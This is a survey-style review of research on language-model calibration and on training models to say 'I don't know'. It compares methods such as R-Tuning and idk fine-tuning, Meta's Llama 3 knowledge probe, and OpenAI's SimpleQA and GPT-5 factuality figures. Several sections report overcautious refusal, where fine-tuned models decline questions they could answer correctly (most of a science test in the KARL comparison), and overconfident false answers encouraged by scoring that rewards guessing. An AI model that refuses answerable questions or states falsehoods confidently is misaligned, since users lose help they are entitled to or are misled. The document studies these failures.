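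Many developers did not release token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them. They asked the model each question ten times and took the share of samples that gave the most common answer. They compared this with several prompts that asked the model to state its confidence. The simplest asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct. Another asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the most likely one. They took this idea from the finding in psychology that considering alternatives reduces people's overconfidence.

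Each cell below gives the expected calibration error (lower is better) for the sampled probability, then for stated confidence with one guess, then for stated confidence with four guesses.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
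| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

When models gave four guesses, their stated confidence had a lower error than the sampled probability in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and the error fell by more than half in eight of them. Asking for one guess helped less, and made both Claude models worse on SciQ. Asking the model to reason step by step first did not consistently help. Asking ChatGPT whether its own answer was true, a variant of P(True), gave worse calibration than the sampled probability on all three datasets.

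These gains in calibration do not necessarily improve discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate each model would be if it answered only the questions it was most confident about, averaged over every possible cut-off. By this measure, stated confidence with four guesses did worse than the sampled probability in seven of the 15 comparisons, including all three for Claude 1. The measure is not a pure test of discrimination, because it also depends on how many answers are right, which a change of prompt can affect. Still, the better-calibrated numbers often gave little or no help to a user deciding which answers to throw away.

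One test shows how much of the calibration error can come from the way a model's words are converted into probabilities. The researchers let GPT-4 choose a phrase such as "almost certain" or "likely" and assigned each phrase a probability based on a survey of 123 people. On TruthfulQA the calibration error was 0.241. When they instead gave each phrase the accuracy that GPT-4 had achieved with it on other questions, the error fell to 0.082. The measure of selective accuracy hardly moved (0.651 before, 0.632 after), so the phrases separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

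They also compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B, whose token probabilities anyone can read. The chat version was generally worse in calibration and selective accuracy, so its probabilities had perhaps become less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as less close to its actual accuracy. This result extended OpenAI's finding to a second developer's model and to open-ended questions. The comparison did not explain why the GPT models were better at stating their confidence than Claude 1 or Llama, and the researchers noted that too little was public about the closed models' training to find out.

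### Overconfidence in later models

More recent work gives less reason to trust the confidence that models state. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, write that researchers have shown both pretrained models and models trained with reinforcement learning to be overconfident. This need not contradict the plot showing good calibration in GPT-4's base model, because a model can assign accurate probabilities to the letters A to D and still state a percentage that is too high. One of the two works they cite for models trained with reinforcement learning is the GPT-4 report, so part of the evidence is not new.

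Developers now also train models to reason by rewarding answers that a program marks correct. Raters' preference for confident prose doesn't affect these rewards, but overconfidence can still grow. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) reports that training on correctness alone often worsens calibration, and that it makes models give more wrong answers in areas outside the training. In Tan and colleagues' comparison of reward functions, binary grading gives the same reward whatever confidence a model states, so it doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately.

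*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers that uses the calibration of base models in a theorem, says that the latest models, which are newer than GPT-4, still produce overconfident falsehoods. Outsiders can seldom repeat the 2023 comparison on a newer commercial model because they would need access to the base version and its token probabilities.

### Schulman's argument against imitation

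A month after the GPT-4 report, Schulman gave a public lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, on how reinforcement learning might make models more truthful. The Berkeley News article *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful* introduced him as ChatGPT's lead developer, and the GPT-4 report lists him as overall lead for reinforcement learning and alignment. The technology site The Decoder published a detailed account of the talk.

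Schulman pictured a pretrained model as containing something like a graph of facts. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples teaches it how to use that graph. If an example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "Sci-Fi", and that fact is already in the graph, the model learns to report facts it has. Another example might ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and give the answer "Solo". If that fact is missing from the graph, the model learns to guess an answer of the right form, even though the example is correct.

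The people who write the examples cannot avoid this, because they don't know which facts a given model has. Copying a stronger model's replies doesn't help either, though the makers of Alpaca had done this, training a small model on the output of a larger OpenAI model. Schulman predicted that a small model trained this way would hallucinate more, since it would learn to answer questions that only the larger model could answer. A few days later, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg retold the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) and added that the copying model may also learn to say "I don't know" about things it does know, because the other model didn't know them.

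Schulman's remedy assumed that a model has some access to its own uncertainty. According to The Decoder, he said that language models seem able to estimate whether they know an answer, at least for simple questions. If so, examples can show a model how to express doubt, question a premise or admit a mistake, and reinforcement learning can then teach it when to do each. Because the reward depends on whether the answer is right, the model can learn over many trials which reply gets the most reward at a given level of internal uncertainty. A model without this internal signal could learn only to hedge more or less often on whole classes of questions.

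### Pricing a hedge

In the UC Berkeley EECS video of the lecture, the chapter "When should you hedge" lasts nearly six minutes. The Decoder's account of the lecture includes no reward values. Goldberg suggested a very high reward for correct answers, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for wrong answers, and warned that this "is not easy to get right". He also wrote that his post went beyond what Schulman had said explicitly, so the ranking of rewards may be his own.

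Suppose, for illustration, that a reward of this kind scores hedged answers separately. A plain correct answer earns 1 point, a hedged correct answer 0.6, and "I don't know" 0. A hedged wrong answer loses 0.4 points and a plain wrong answer loses 2. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is 3p − 2 for stating the answer plainly and p − 0.4 for hedging. It should abstain when p is below 40%, hedge between 40% and 80%, and answer plainly above 80%. This is the threshold rule from decision theory with a second threshold added.

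The same example illustrates an obstacle that Schulman described. At the time, OpenAI trained its reward model on rankings, which did not effectively convey how much better one reply was than another. Even a perfect ranking of all five outcomes would not determine either threshold. If an unhedged wrong answer loses 10 points instead of 2, the ranking stays the same, but the model should hedge unless it is at least 96% sure.

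Long replies add further difficulties because they usually mix true and false statements, and a program may contain a single error in 100 lines. Raters also often lack the information to check a claim, and Schulman conceded that RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". Goldberg also noted that a model that never says "I don't know" when training starts can never earn the reward for saying it. He proposed teaching the phrase by example first, though he worried that the model might then overuse it.

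Goldberg claimed that the case against imitation "provably holds", but his post has neither a formal proof nor an experiment. Some readers argued in the comments that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's parameters, so the "Solo" example might teach the model the missing fact. Goldberg had partly anticipated this objection in his post. He wrote that memorising one answer does no harm, but that such training is meant to change how the model handles questions it has not seen, and it may learn to invent answers to those.

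Another reader cited OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-authored. In its results, models trained only to imitate human examples hallucinated less than models that then went through RLHF. A third reader replied that this held only for the largest model. The InstructGPT figures counted invented details in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should come from a supplied text. They are therefore weak evidence about Schulman's argument, which concerned questions that a model must answer from memory.

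### The lecture as evidence of influence

By April 2023, Schulman, who was in charge of reinforcement learning at OpenAI, was reasoning from the premise that models can tell what they know. His lecture does not show that OpenAI trained models with a reward for hedging or abstaining. He said that the company was using ranking-based rewards and that the right form of reward was an open problem.

The source of Schulman's premise is less clear. The Decoder mentions only Alpaca and WebGPT, OpenAI's system for answering questions with cited sources, and neither is a study of self-knowledge. Goldberg's retelling doesn't mention such a study either. Secondhand accounts can leave out a citation on a slide, so Schulman may have credited Kadavath and colleagues or someone else. He may just as well have relied on OpenAI's own calibration plot of the base GPT-4, published a month before.

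The evidence of an overlap in staff is firmer. OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4's reinforcement learning and alignment work includes Stephanie Lin, who had taught GPT-3 to state its confidence, and Jacob Menick, a lead author of the GopherCite paper. It credits both with contributing to the training data, and Lin also with work on model safety and refusals. So people who had done some of the early research helped post-train GPT-4, and the model's calibration got worse after post-training. The report does not state whether Lin or Menick worked on confidence or abstention.

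## Fine-tuning models to decline questions they cannot answer, 2023 to 2024

Schulman argued in April 2023 that fine-tuning on correct answers can teach a model to guess, because the people who write the answers don't know which facts the model has. Between November 2023 and January 2024, three groups of researchers, mostly at universities, published similar methods for avoiding this problem. They tested a model to find out what it could answer, then wrote training replies to match. They used openly available models, mainly Meta's Llama and related models, so their data and results are far better documented than anything from a commercial developer.

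### From sampled answers to training labels

Researchers start with questions that have accepted answers, such as those in the trivia collection TriviaQA. They ask the model each question, usually several times and with some randomness, and a program checks the replies. If the model is right often enough, the question counts as known to that model, and otherwise as unknown. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer the known questions and to say something like "I don't know" to the rest.

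The studies differed on how often a model had to answer a question correctly for it to count as known. The main method in *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) used only one answer per question. In *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023), a question counted as known if at least one of ten sampled answers was right. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also sampled ten answers, but normally required all ten to be right.

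If a model is asked ten times where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, it might say Paris (the accepted answer) seven times, Lyon twice and Rome once. The methods turn these ten answers into very different training examples.

| Method | Rule | Reply the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | Compare a single attempt with the accepted answer | "Paris", followed by "I am sure" if the attempt was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong |
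| Absolute (Yang and colleagues) | Known if at least one of ten is right | "Paris" |
| Multisample (Yang and colleagues) | One training example for each attempt | "Paris" in seven examples, an apology for being unable to answer in three |
| Idk fine-tuning (Cheng and colleagues) | Known only if all ten are right | A statement that the question is beyond the model's knowledge |

The two cut-offs imply very different penalties for a mistake. By the rule t = L/(1 + L), answering at a 10% chance of success makes sense only if the penalty for an error is no more than a ninth of a point. Requiring a chance above 90% makes sense if the penalty is nine points or more. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of a model's chance of success. A model that gets a question right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of answering it correctly ten times in a row, so the strictest rule will usually mark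 the question unknown. A model that gets a question right 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one correct answer in ten, which is enough for the Absolute rule to mark it known.

Multisample's training data closely resemble those for P(IK), but Kadavath and colleagues had used theirs to train a predictor, while Yang and colleagues trained the model's replies. Cheng and colleagues say they took the idea of measuring confidence by repeated sampling from Kadavath's group and from Lin and colleagues, and remark that neither had taught a model to decline. They thus gave a reason for their training choice, but they were a research group explaining an experiment, not a developer explaining a product.

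### Errors avoided and correct answers lost

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 8,000 TriviaQA questions and scored useful and harmful caution separately. Their prudence score is the share of questions the trained model declines out of those that the original model failed to answer correctly and the trained model still cannot. Their over-conservativeness score is the share it declines out of those the original model answered correctly. All figures below are percentages on TriviaQA test questions.

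| Version of the model | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 73.7 |
| Fine-tuned on the accepted answers | 0 | 0 | 71.5 |
| Original, with a prompt allowing it to admit ignorance | 33.8 | 12.5 | 64.7 |
| Absolute | 47.7 | 9.9 | 71.3 |
| Absolute, with confidence stated in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 73.3 |
| Multisample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 68.9 |

Fine-tuning clearly worked better than the prompt, and labels that kept some information about the model's success rate worked better than labels that only divided questions into known and unknown. Multisample declined more of the unanswerable questions than any other method, but it also declined nearly one in six of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. Accuracy fell less than might be expected from this, partly because replies that express doubt but contain the right answer count as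 correct. Ratings of the model's general helpfulness hardly changed.

Cheng and colleagues used much stricter labels, and their model lost far more correct answers. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model answered 45% of the 11,313 test questions correctly ten times out of ten. After fine-tuning, it answered 28.6% of all questions correctly and 6.0% wrongly, and rightly declined 46.2%. The remaining 19.2%, which it also declined, made up more than two in five of the questions it could answer reliably. Further training on pairs of better and worse replies, called direct preference optimization, raised correct answers to 39.3% of all questions but lowered justified refusals to 38.6%.

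Cheng and colleagues scored each model by its "truthful rate", which adds correct answers to justified refusals. It rose from 66.9% with a prompt alone to 74.8% after fine-tuning, and to 79.0% when a reward model picked the best of ten replies. However, the measure favors refusal. A model that declined every question would score 55.0% on these questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries used to test transfer, it would score 75.4%, higher than the 72.3% reached by the best of their trained models.

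The main version of R-Tuning always gives an answer and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure". Zhang and colleagues judged it by average precision, which ranks answers by confidence and averages the share correct at successive cut-offs. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in ten of twelve comparisons across three model sizes and two datasets. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, it led by less than half a point when the test covered the same subjects as the training. The gains were larger for the 13-billion-parameter model on MMLU (68.9 against 51.9 on subjects covered in training).

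Another variant replaced the answer to each unknown question with an expression of ignorance. On ParaRel, the largest model trained this way answered 44% of the questions and got 87% of those right, so it answered 38% of all questions correctly and 6% incorrectly. With ordinary fine-tuning, it answered every question and got 67% right and 33% wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a declined question earns none, the more cautious model scores higher only when a wrong answer loses more than about one point.

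### What the models had learned to recognize

A model can learn to decline from cues in the question, with little reference to its own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that their largest model refused 96% of the trick questions in a set called FalseQA, compared with 6% after ordinary fine-tuning. But a model needs no self-knowledge to recognize that a request to explain why mice can catch cats is odd. When the variant trained to express ignorance was asked the question about Le Bas, it falsely replied that the answer was "impossible to know", when "I don't know" would have been true. The researchers had drawn the replies from a list of 16 stock expressions, which included claims about what humans know.

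Their smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, learned to refuse questions but not to tell which ones it should refuse. On MMLU questions from familiar subjects, it answered fewer than 6% and got 22% of those right, which is no better than guessing at random among the four options.

Other tests are more encouraging. Yang and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023 whose answers their model could not have known, and another 1,000 that it had already answered correctly. The version trained to state numerical confidence declined 87% of the unknown questions and only 5% of the known ones. The Absolute version declined 34% and 8%, respectively. The training used only trivia, so the skill carried over, although a model may also treat questions about recent scientific papers as hard for reasons unrelated to what it has memorized.

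Cheng and colleagues came closer to testing self-knowledge when they trained Llama on labels of which questions two other models, Mistral and Baichuan, knew the answers to. The truthful rate fell from 74.8% with Llama's own labels to 69.0% with Mistral's and 61.9% with Baichuan's, and they concluded that the labels must come from the model being trained. But the other models' labels marked more questions as unknown, which by itself makes a model refuse more. The experiment therefore doesn't separate self-knowledge from a general sense of which questions are hard, a problem that Kadavath and colleagues had also left open.

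### Training on facts the model lacks

Schulman had predicted that training a model on unfamiliar facts would teach it to guess, and Yang and colleagues saw a hint of this. When they fine-tuned a model on TriviaQA's accepted answers, about a quarter of which it could hardly have known, its accuracy on the 1,000 easy questions dropped from 100% to 87.7%.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) at Google Research and the Technion in Israel ran a controlled test of the conjecture. They cited the lectures and posts that had spread it, including Schulman's and Goldberg's. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, and questions based on Wikidata facts, such as where a place is or who founded an organization.

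To measure what PaLM knew, the researchers asked each question under ten prompts. For each prompt they took the model's top-choice answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as HighlyKnown if the top choice was right under every prompt, MaybeKnown if it was right under only some, and WeaklyKnown if the right answer appeared only among the random samples. If the right answer never appeared, they classed the fact as Unknown, and these facts made up 36% of the collection.

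They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of examples and tested them on different questions. The copies always had to answer, so lower accuracy meant more wrong answers. The researchers either stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after five to ten passes through the data, or continued for 50 passes. The table gives accuracy at both points, in percent, for models trained on one kind of fact.

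| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions: early stop | All test questions: 50 passes | HighlyKnown test questions: early stop | HighlyKnown test questions: 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

As the bottom row shows, after long training on facts it didn't know, the model got almost half of the test questions it had known best wrong, though it had answered nearly all of them correctly when training was stopped early. It also got worse at kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are made it worse at naming founders.

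PaLM learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others, and they did almost no harm until it had learned them. Across all the mixtures and stages of training, a simple formula predicted test accuracy well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned),

where both quantities are shares of the whole training set. If the model learns unknown examples amounting to a tenth of the set, accuracy falls by about 0.8 points. The formula explained 86% of the variation, or 95% with slightly different numbers on the unseen kinds of question.

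Developers can stop training early or remove examples the model doesn't know. Removing them did not lower accuracy at the early stop and prevented most of the later decline. Gekhman and colleagues also tried a training set in which the model didn't know half the examples, and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of these right, compared with 43.0% when it had to answer every question. Over the full test, relabelling removed about five errors for each correct answer lost. Accuracy on the attempted questions stayed at 61.8% through 50 passes over the training data. The researchers thought relabelling might be the most promising remedy.

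They acknowledged that they tested only one model on short questions, without mixing in the other tasks that a real assistant's training would include. *Alignment for Honesty* supports their findings with results from a different model, but its comparison is much less controlled. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) repeats the criticism that such studies rely mainly on questions answered from memory and mix several types of knowledge. It also describes later evidence for a mechanism in which, after a model learns new facts, the words used as answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

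### The knowledge probe in Llama 3

Two months after that preprint, Meta published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a long technical report on its new family of models. Its short section on factuality states the principle that post-training should make a model "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge, citing Gekhman and colleagues' study and the 2020 BlenderBot paper by Mielke and colleagues. The phrase resembles the title of the Anthropic study, which the passage does not cite.

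Meta then describes a "knowledge probing technique" in six steps.

1. Take a snippet of text from the pretraining data. Llama 3 has therefore seen the information at least once, and the probe tests whether it can recall it.
2. Prompt Llama 3 to write a factual question about the snippet. This replaces a ready-made collection like TriviaQA and can cover any subject in the pretraining data.
3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
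4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the snippet as the reference.
5. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is informative. This separates a definite false claim from a vague reply or an admission of ignorance.
6. Where the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to serve as the training reply.

Meta said it wanted the model to answer only what it has knowledge about and to refuse when unsure. The sixth step is narrower, because it produces refusals only when the model's wrong answers are consistent. If Llama 3 gave the right answer three times in ten, it would be unsure by any ordinary standard, but this step would presumably not produce a refusal. In this respect the probe resembles Yang and colleagues' lenient threshold and the Google study's Unknown category, and it should suppress fewer correct answers than a ten-out-of-ten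 rule.

A true answer can also be labelled wrong if it contradicts a mistaken snippet. Meta acknowledged that pretraining data is not always correct or consistent, and collected a limited set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

The factuality section contains no results, such as hallucination rates before and after training or the number of questions wrongly declined. It also omits the number of samples per question, the cut-off for "consistently", the amount of data and the proportion of refusals, and it doesn't mention a penalty for errors. Meta documents teaching abstention through generated examples, not through a calibration target or a new way of grading.

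For the two cited works, this is the strongest grade of evidence, a stated reason. Meta's probe has much in common with the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, who had sampled a model's answers to find facts it didn't know and trained it to say "I don't know" when asked about them. It has little in common with the BlenderBot method of Mielke and colleagues, which kept the chatbot answering and changed only its tone. Mielke and colleagues seem to have supplied the general idea of matching what a model says to what it knows, rather than the method.

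Given the two-month interval, Meta could also have designed the probe first and found the support for it afterwards. A later version of the Google paper says its insights were used in Llama 3's fine-tuning, but it cites Meta's own report for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

The link between Llama 3 and the Anthropic study by Kadavath and colleagues rests on a shared method, the third grade of evidence, because Meta also labelled questions by whether the model's own sampled answers were correct. Several other papers had described that procedure by mid-2024, so the match is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2022. The study could also have influenced Meta indirectly through the Google researchers, who cited it for their working definition of knowledge, that a model knows an answer if it produces it when asked. They also tried using P(True) to find unknown facts, but it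 worked less well than sampling, because after fine-tuning the model could answer more of the questions that P(True) had marked unknown. Meta had Llama 3 judge its answers against a text, and did not ask it how sure it was either. If the Anthropic study influenced Llama 3, it did so through its way of making labels rather than its finding that models can evaluate themselves.

The three papers on teaching refusal also used the method before Llama 3, and the factuality section of the Llama 3 paper doesn't cite them either.

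### Anthropic's claims for Claude 2.1 and Claude 3

Anthropic carried out much of the research on self-knowledge. It said that Claude 2.1, released in November 2023, made fewer false statements than its predecessor and was more likely to decline than to give a wrong answer. It also said that Claude 3, released in March 2024, gave fewer incorrect answers than its predecessor.

These claims are about results that several kinds of training could have produced. Anthropic might have labelled questions by sampling the models' answers, rewarded admissions of doubt in its preference data, or given the models more knowledge. Even a model that declined questions at random would make fewer false statements.

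The claims show only that the training came after the 2022 study, which is the weakest grade of evidence that the study shaped it. Some of the same people worked on that study and on Anthropic's earlier RLHF paper, so a closer connection is plausible. The second grade would require evidence that Kadavath and colleagues, or some of them, worked on this part of the training for Claude 2.1 or Claude 3.

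### Excessive refusal in later tests

By 2026, researchers used this kind of fine-tuning as a baseline to beat, and their main complaint was that it made models refuse too often. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied a version of R-Tuning to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, replacing the uncertain answers with "I don't know". They trained it on Natural Questions and also tested it on trivia, biomedical questions and multiple-choice science questions. Each cell in the middle columns gives the percentages of correct, declined and wrong answers. The last column, calculated from these figures, gives the error penalty L at which the two versions would score the same.

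| Test | Prompt only | After R-Tuning | Break-even L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 24.8 / 56.8 / 18.4 | 0.4 |
| TriviaQA | 71.6 / 1.3 / 27.1 | 55.4 / 35.9 / 8.7 | 0.9 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 | 27.9 / 65.6 / 6.5 | 0.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 81.7 / 0.3 / 18.0 | 10.3 / 87.8 / 1.9 | 4.4 |

On Natural Questions, the training is worthwhile even if an error loses only half a point. On the science test, the model declined almost nine in ten questions, although it could have answered eight in ten correctly, so the same training is worthwhile only if the penalty for errors is very large. Refusal learned on one dataset seems to transfer to new types of task no more reliably than P(IK) did.

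Gao and colleagues were promoting a rival method, reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining, so they had no incentive to make R-Tuning perform as well as it could. Still, they reasonably attribute its problems to labels that are made before training and go out of date as the model's abilities change.

The "prompt only" column also provides outside evidence about Meta's training, because Llama 3.1 8B belongs to the family described in the Llama 3 report. Even when prompted to abstain if uncertain, the model declined 6% of Natural Questions and got 55% wrong. Without a version trained the same way but without the knowledge probe, nobody can say how much the probe helped, but the model evidently still guessed often.

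Other recent work goes beyond counting refusals. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) trains open models to express confidence, using few labelled answers, and introduces a large benchmark for testing this across tasks. It covers only single questions with short text answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) compares a model's answer to a question with its reply when asked whether it knows the answer. In one example, a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it did not know when the words "Do you know the answer?" came before the question. In another, it said it did not know when asked the question directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. Additional training made its replies consistent in both cases. These examples were hand-picked, so they do not show how often such failures occur,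 but a test that used only one wording would have missed both.

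## What OpenAI measured and trained for GPT-5 in 2025

Meta explained how it taught Llama 3 to refuse questions but published no results. OpenAI, by contrast, published many figures on false claims by GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, but very little about the training behind those figures. The exception is that it described a reward for admitting that a task is impossible.

### SimpleQA and its three outcomes

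Some of the figures come from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. A typical question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that one person wrote each question and a second had to reach the same answer independently. The question writers also checked four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one answer was wrong. The researchers estimated from a check of 1,000 questions that about 3% of the set is faulty.

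A ChatGPT-based grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Hedging doesn't change the grade if the reply still gives an answer. "It may be James, but please check" is correct if the name is right and incorrect if it is wrong. The test therefore records abstention but gives no credit for the kind of hedging that Mielke and colleagues had trained BlenderBot to do.

The table shows results, in percent, for four of the paper's eight models. The last column, calculated from the others, gives points per 100 questions when each error loses one point.

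| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | F-score | Score with L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 8.2 | −14.5 |

The F-score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one over all questions and one over attempted questions. Adam Kalai, who later argued for penalizing errors, pointed out to the researchers that it still rewards guessing, because an answer with a better than even chance of being right always raises it. In practice the bar is lower still. If a model attempts a of N questions and gets c right, its F-score is

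F = 2c/(N + a).

One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator, so it raises F whenever p > F/2. For GPT-4o, any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right would raise the score. Wei and colleagues offered a fixed penalty for errors as an alternative that avoids this loophole. The penalty changes the ranking of models considerably. When each error loses one point, Claude 3 Haiku, which declined three questions in four and answered only one in twenty correctly, beats GPT-4o.

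OpenAI also tested calibration on SimpleQA in two ways. When asked for a best guess and a percentage confidence, every model overstated its confidence. The researchers then asked each question 100 times and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right. The two rose together for every model and roughly matched for o1-preview. Tian and colleagues had found stated confidence better calibrated than answer frequency in most of their comparisons. The choice of questions may explain some of the overconfidence on SimpleQA, since the question writers removed any question for which all four sampled answers were right. This left a set on which a GPT-4 model's confident answers are wrong unusually often.

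SimpleQA is good evidence that the people who designed OpenAI's tests knew about the studies of self-knowledge. Schulman is one of its eight authors, and the paper presents its calibration tests as building on earlier work, notably that of Kadavath and colleagues. But it doesn't credit that work for the three grades or the error penalty, and a test of finished models doesn't show how OpenAI trained them.

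### More answers from o3, right and wrong

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which produce a long chain of intermediate text before they reply. Their system card, OpenAI's term for a report on a model's safety tests, compared them with the earlier o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people (OpenAI, 2025). The figures are percentages.

| Model | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: hallucination rate | PersonQA: accuracy | PersonQA: hallucination rate |
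|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 44 | 47 | 16 |
| o3 | 49 | 51 | 59 | 33 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 36 | 48 |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, so it made more accurate claims and more false ones. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand why.

The numbers fit that description if both rates count all questions, as they appear to. In that case, o1 declined 37% of the PersonQA questions and o3 only 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 29 more answers than o1, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns zero, o3 scores higher than o1 as long as a wrong answer loses less than about 0.7 points. So o3 was not simply less knowledgeable than o1, because it also answered questions that o1 would have declined.

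The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA, and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines. The result matters here because OpenAI measured most of GPT-5's progress against o3.

### Fewer false claims in long replies

GPT-5 in ChatGPT is a pair of models with a router that chooses between them. The fast model, gpt-5-main, succeeded GPT-4o, and the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, succeeded o3. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI ran both models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on, and had another language model check the replies against the web.

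By this measure, the share of factual claims containing an error was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o. The share of replies with at least one major error was 78% and 44% lower, respectively. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), rounded these reply-level reductions to 80% and 45% and omitted the word "major". *GPT-5 Is Here*, a post in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, gives error rates of 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking against 22% for o3, and 11.6% for gpt-5-main against 20.6% for GPT-4o. The post links these rates to the claim-level reductions, but they match only the reply-level ones, so they are the shares of replies with a major error.

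Human checkers agreed with the automatic grader on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader had usually caught an error that the humans missed. Even so, disagreement on a quarter of claims is a lot when the error rates are this low. If the grader wrongly flags true claims equally often for both models, the real improvement is larger than the reported one. If it is more lenient toward one model's style, the comparison is unreliable, and the agreement figure can't rule that out.

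OpenAI also used two public sets of prompts that call for long replies. LongFact covers concepts and particular objects, such as people and places, and FActScore consists of requests for biographies. For both sets, OpenAI had o3 list the claims in each reply and check them online. The table gives the percentage of claims that were false, taken from the system card's charts for models with and without browsing. The last row comes from a separate OpenAI announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), whose figures for GPT-5 and o3 are slightly lower than the card's.

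| Model | LongFact: concepts | LongFact: objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, no browsing | 5.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |
| gpt-5-thinking, no browsing | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| o3, browsing | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking, browsing | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1, no browsing | 0.7 | 1.1 | 6.7 |

Browsing eliminated about three quarters of o3's errors in biographies, so most of those errors were about facts it could have looked up. But gpt-5-thinking without browsing did better than o3 with browsing on all three sets, which means browsing can't fully explain its improvement over o3.

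The fall looks less impressive beside the last row, which shows that GPT-4.1, an older model without the long reasoning step, already had error rates on LongFact as low as GPT-5's. On those prompts, GPT-5 seems to have fixed a weakness of o3 rather than reached a new level of accuracy. On the biographies, GPT-5 improved more clearly over both o3 and GPT-4.1.

Abstention that is hard to detect may have contributed to these results. A model writing a biography can leave out a date it is unsure of, avoiding a false claim without saying "I don't know". In the tests without browsing, OpenAI also told the grader to ignore statements such as "I'm not finding" a topic, so admitting ignorance did not count as an error. OpenAI did not report the number of claims per reply, which would help distinguish greater knowledge from greater caution.

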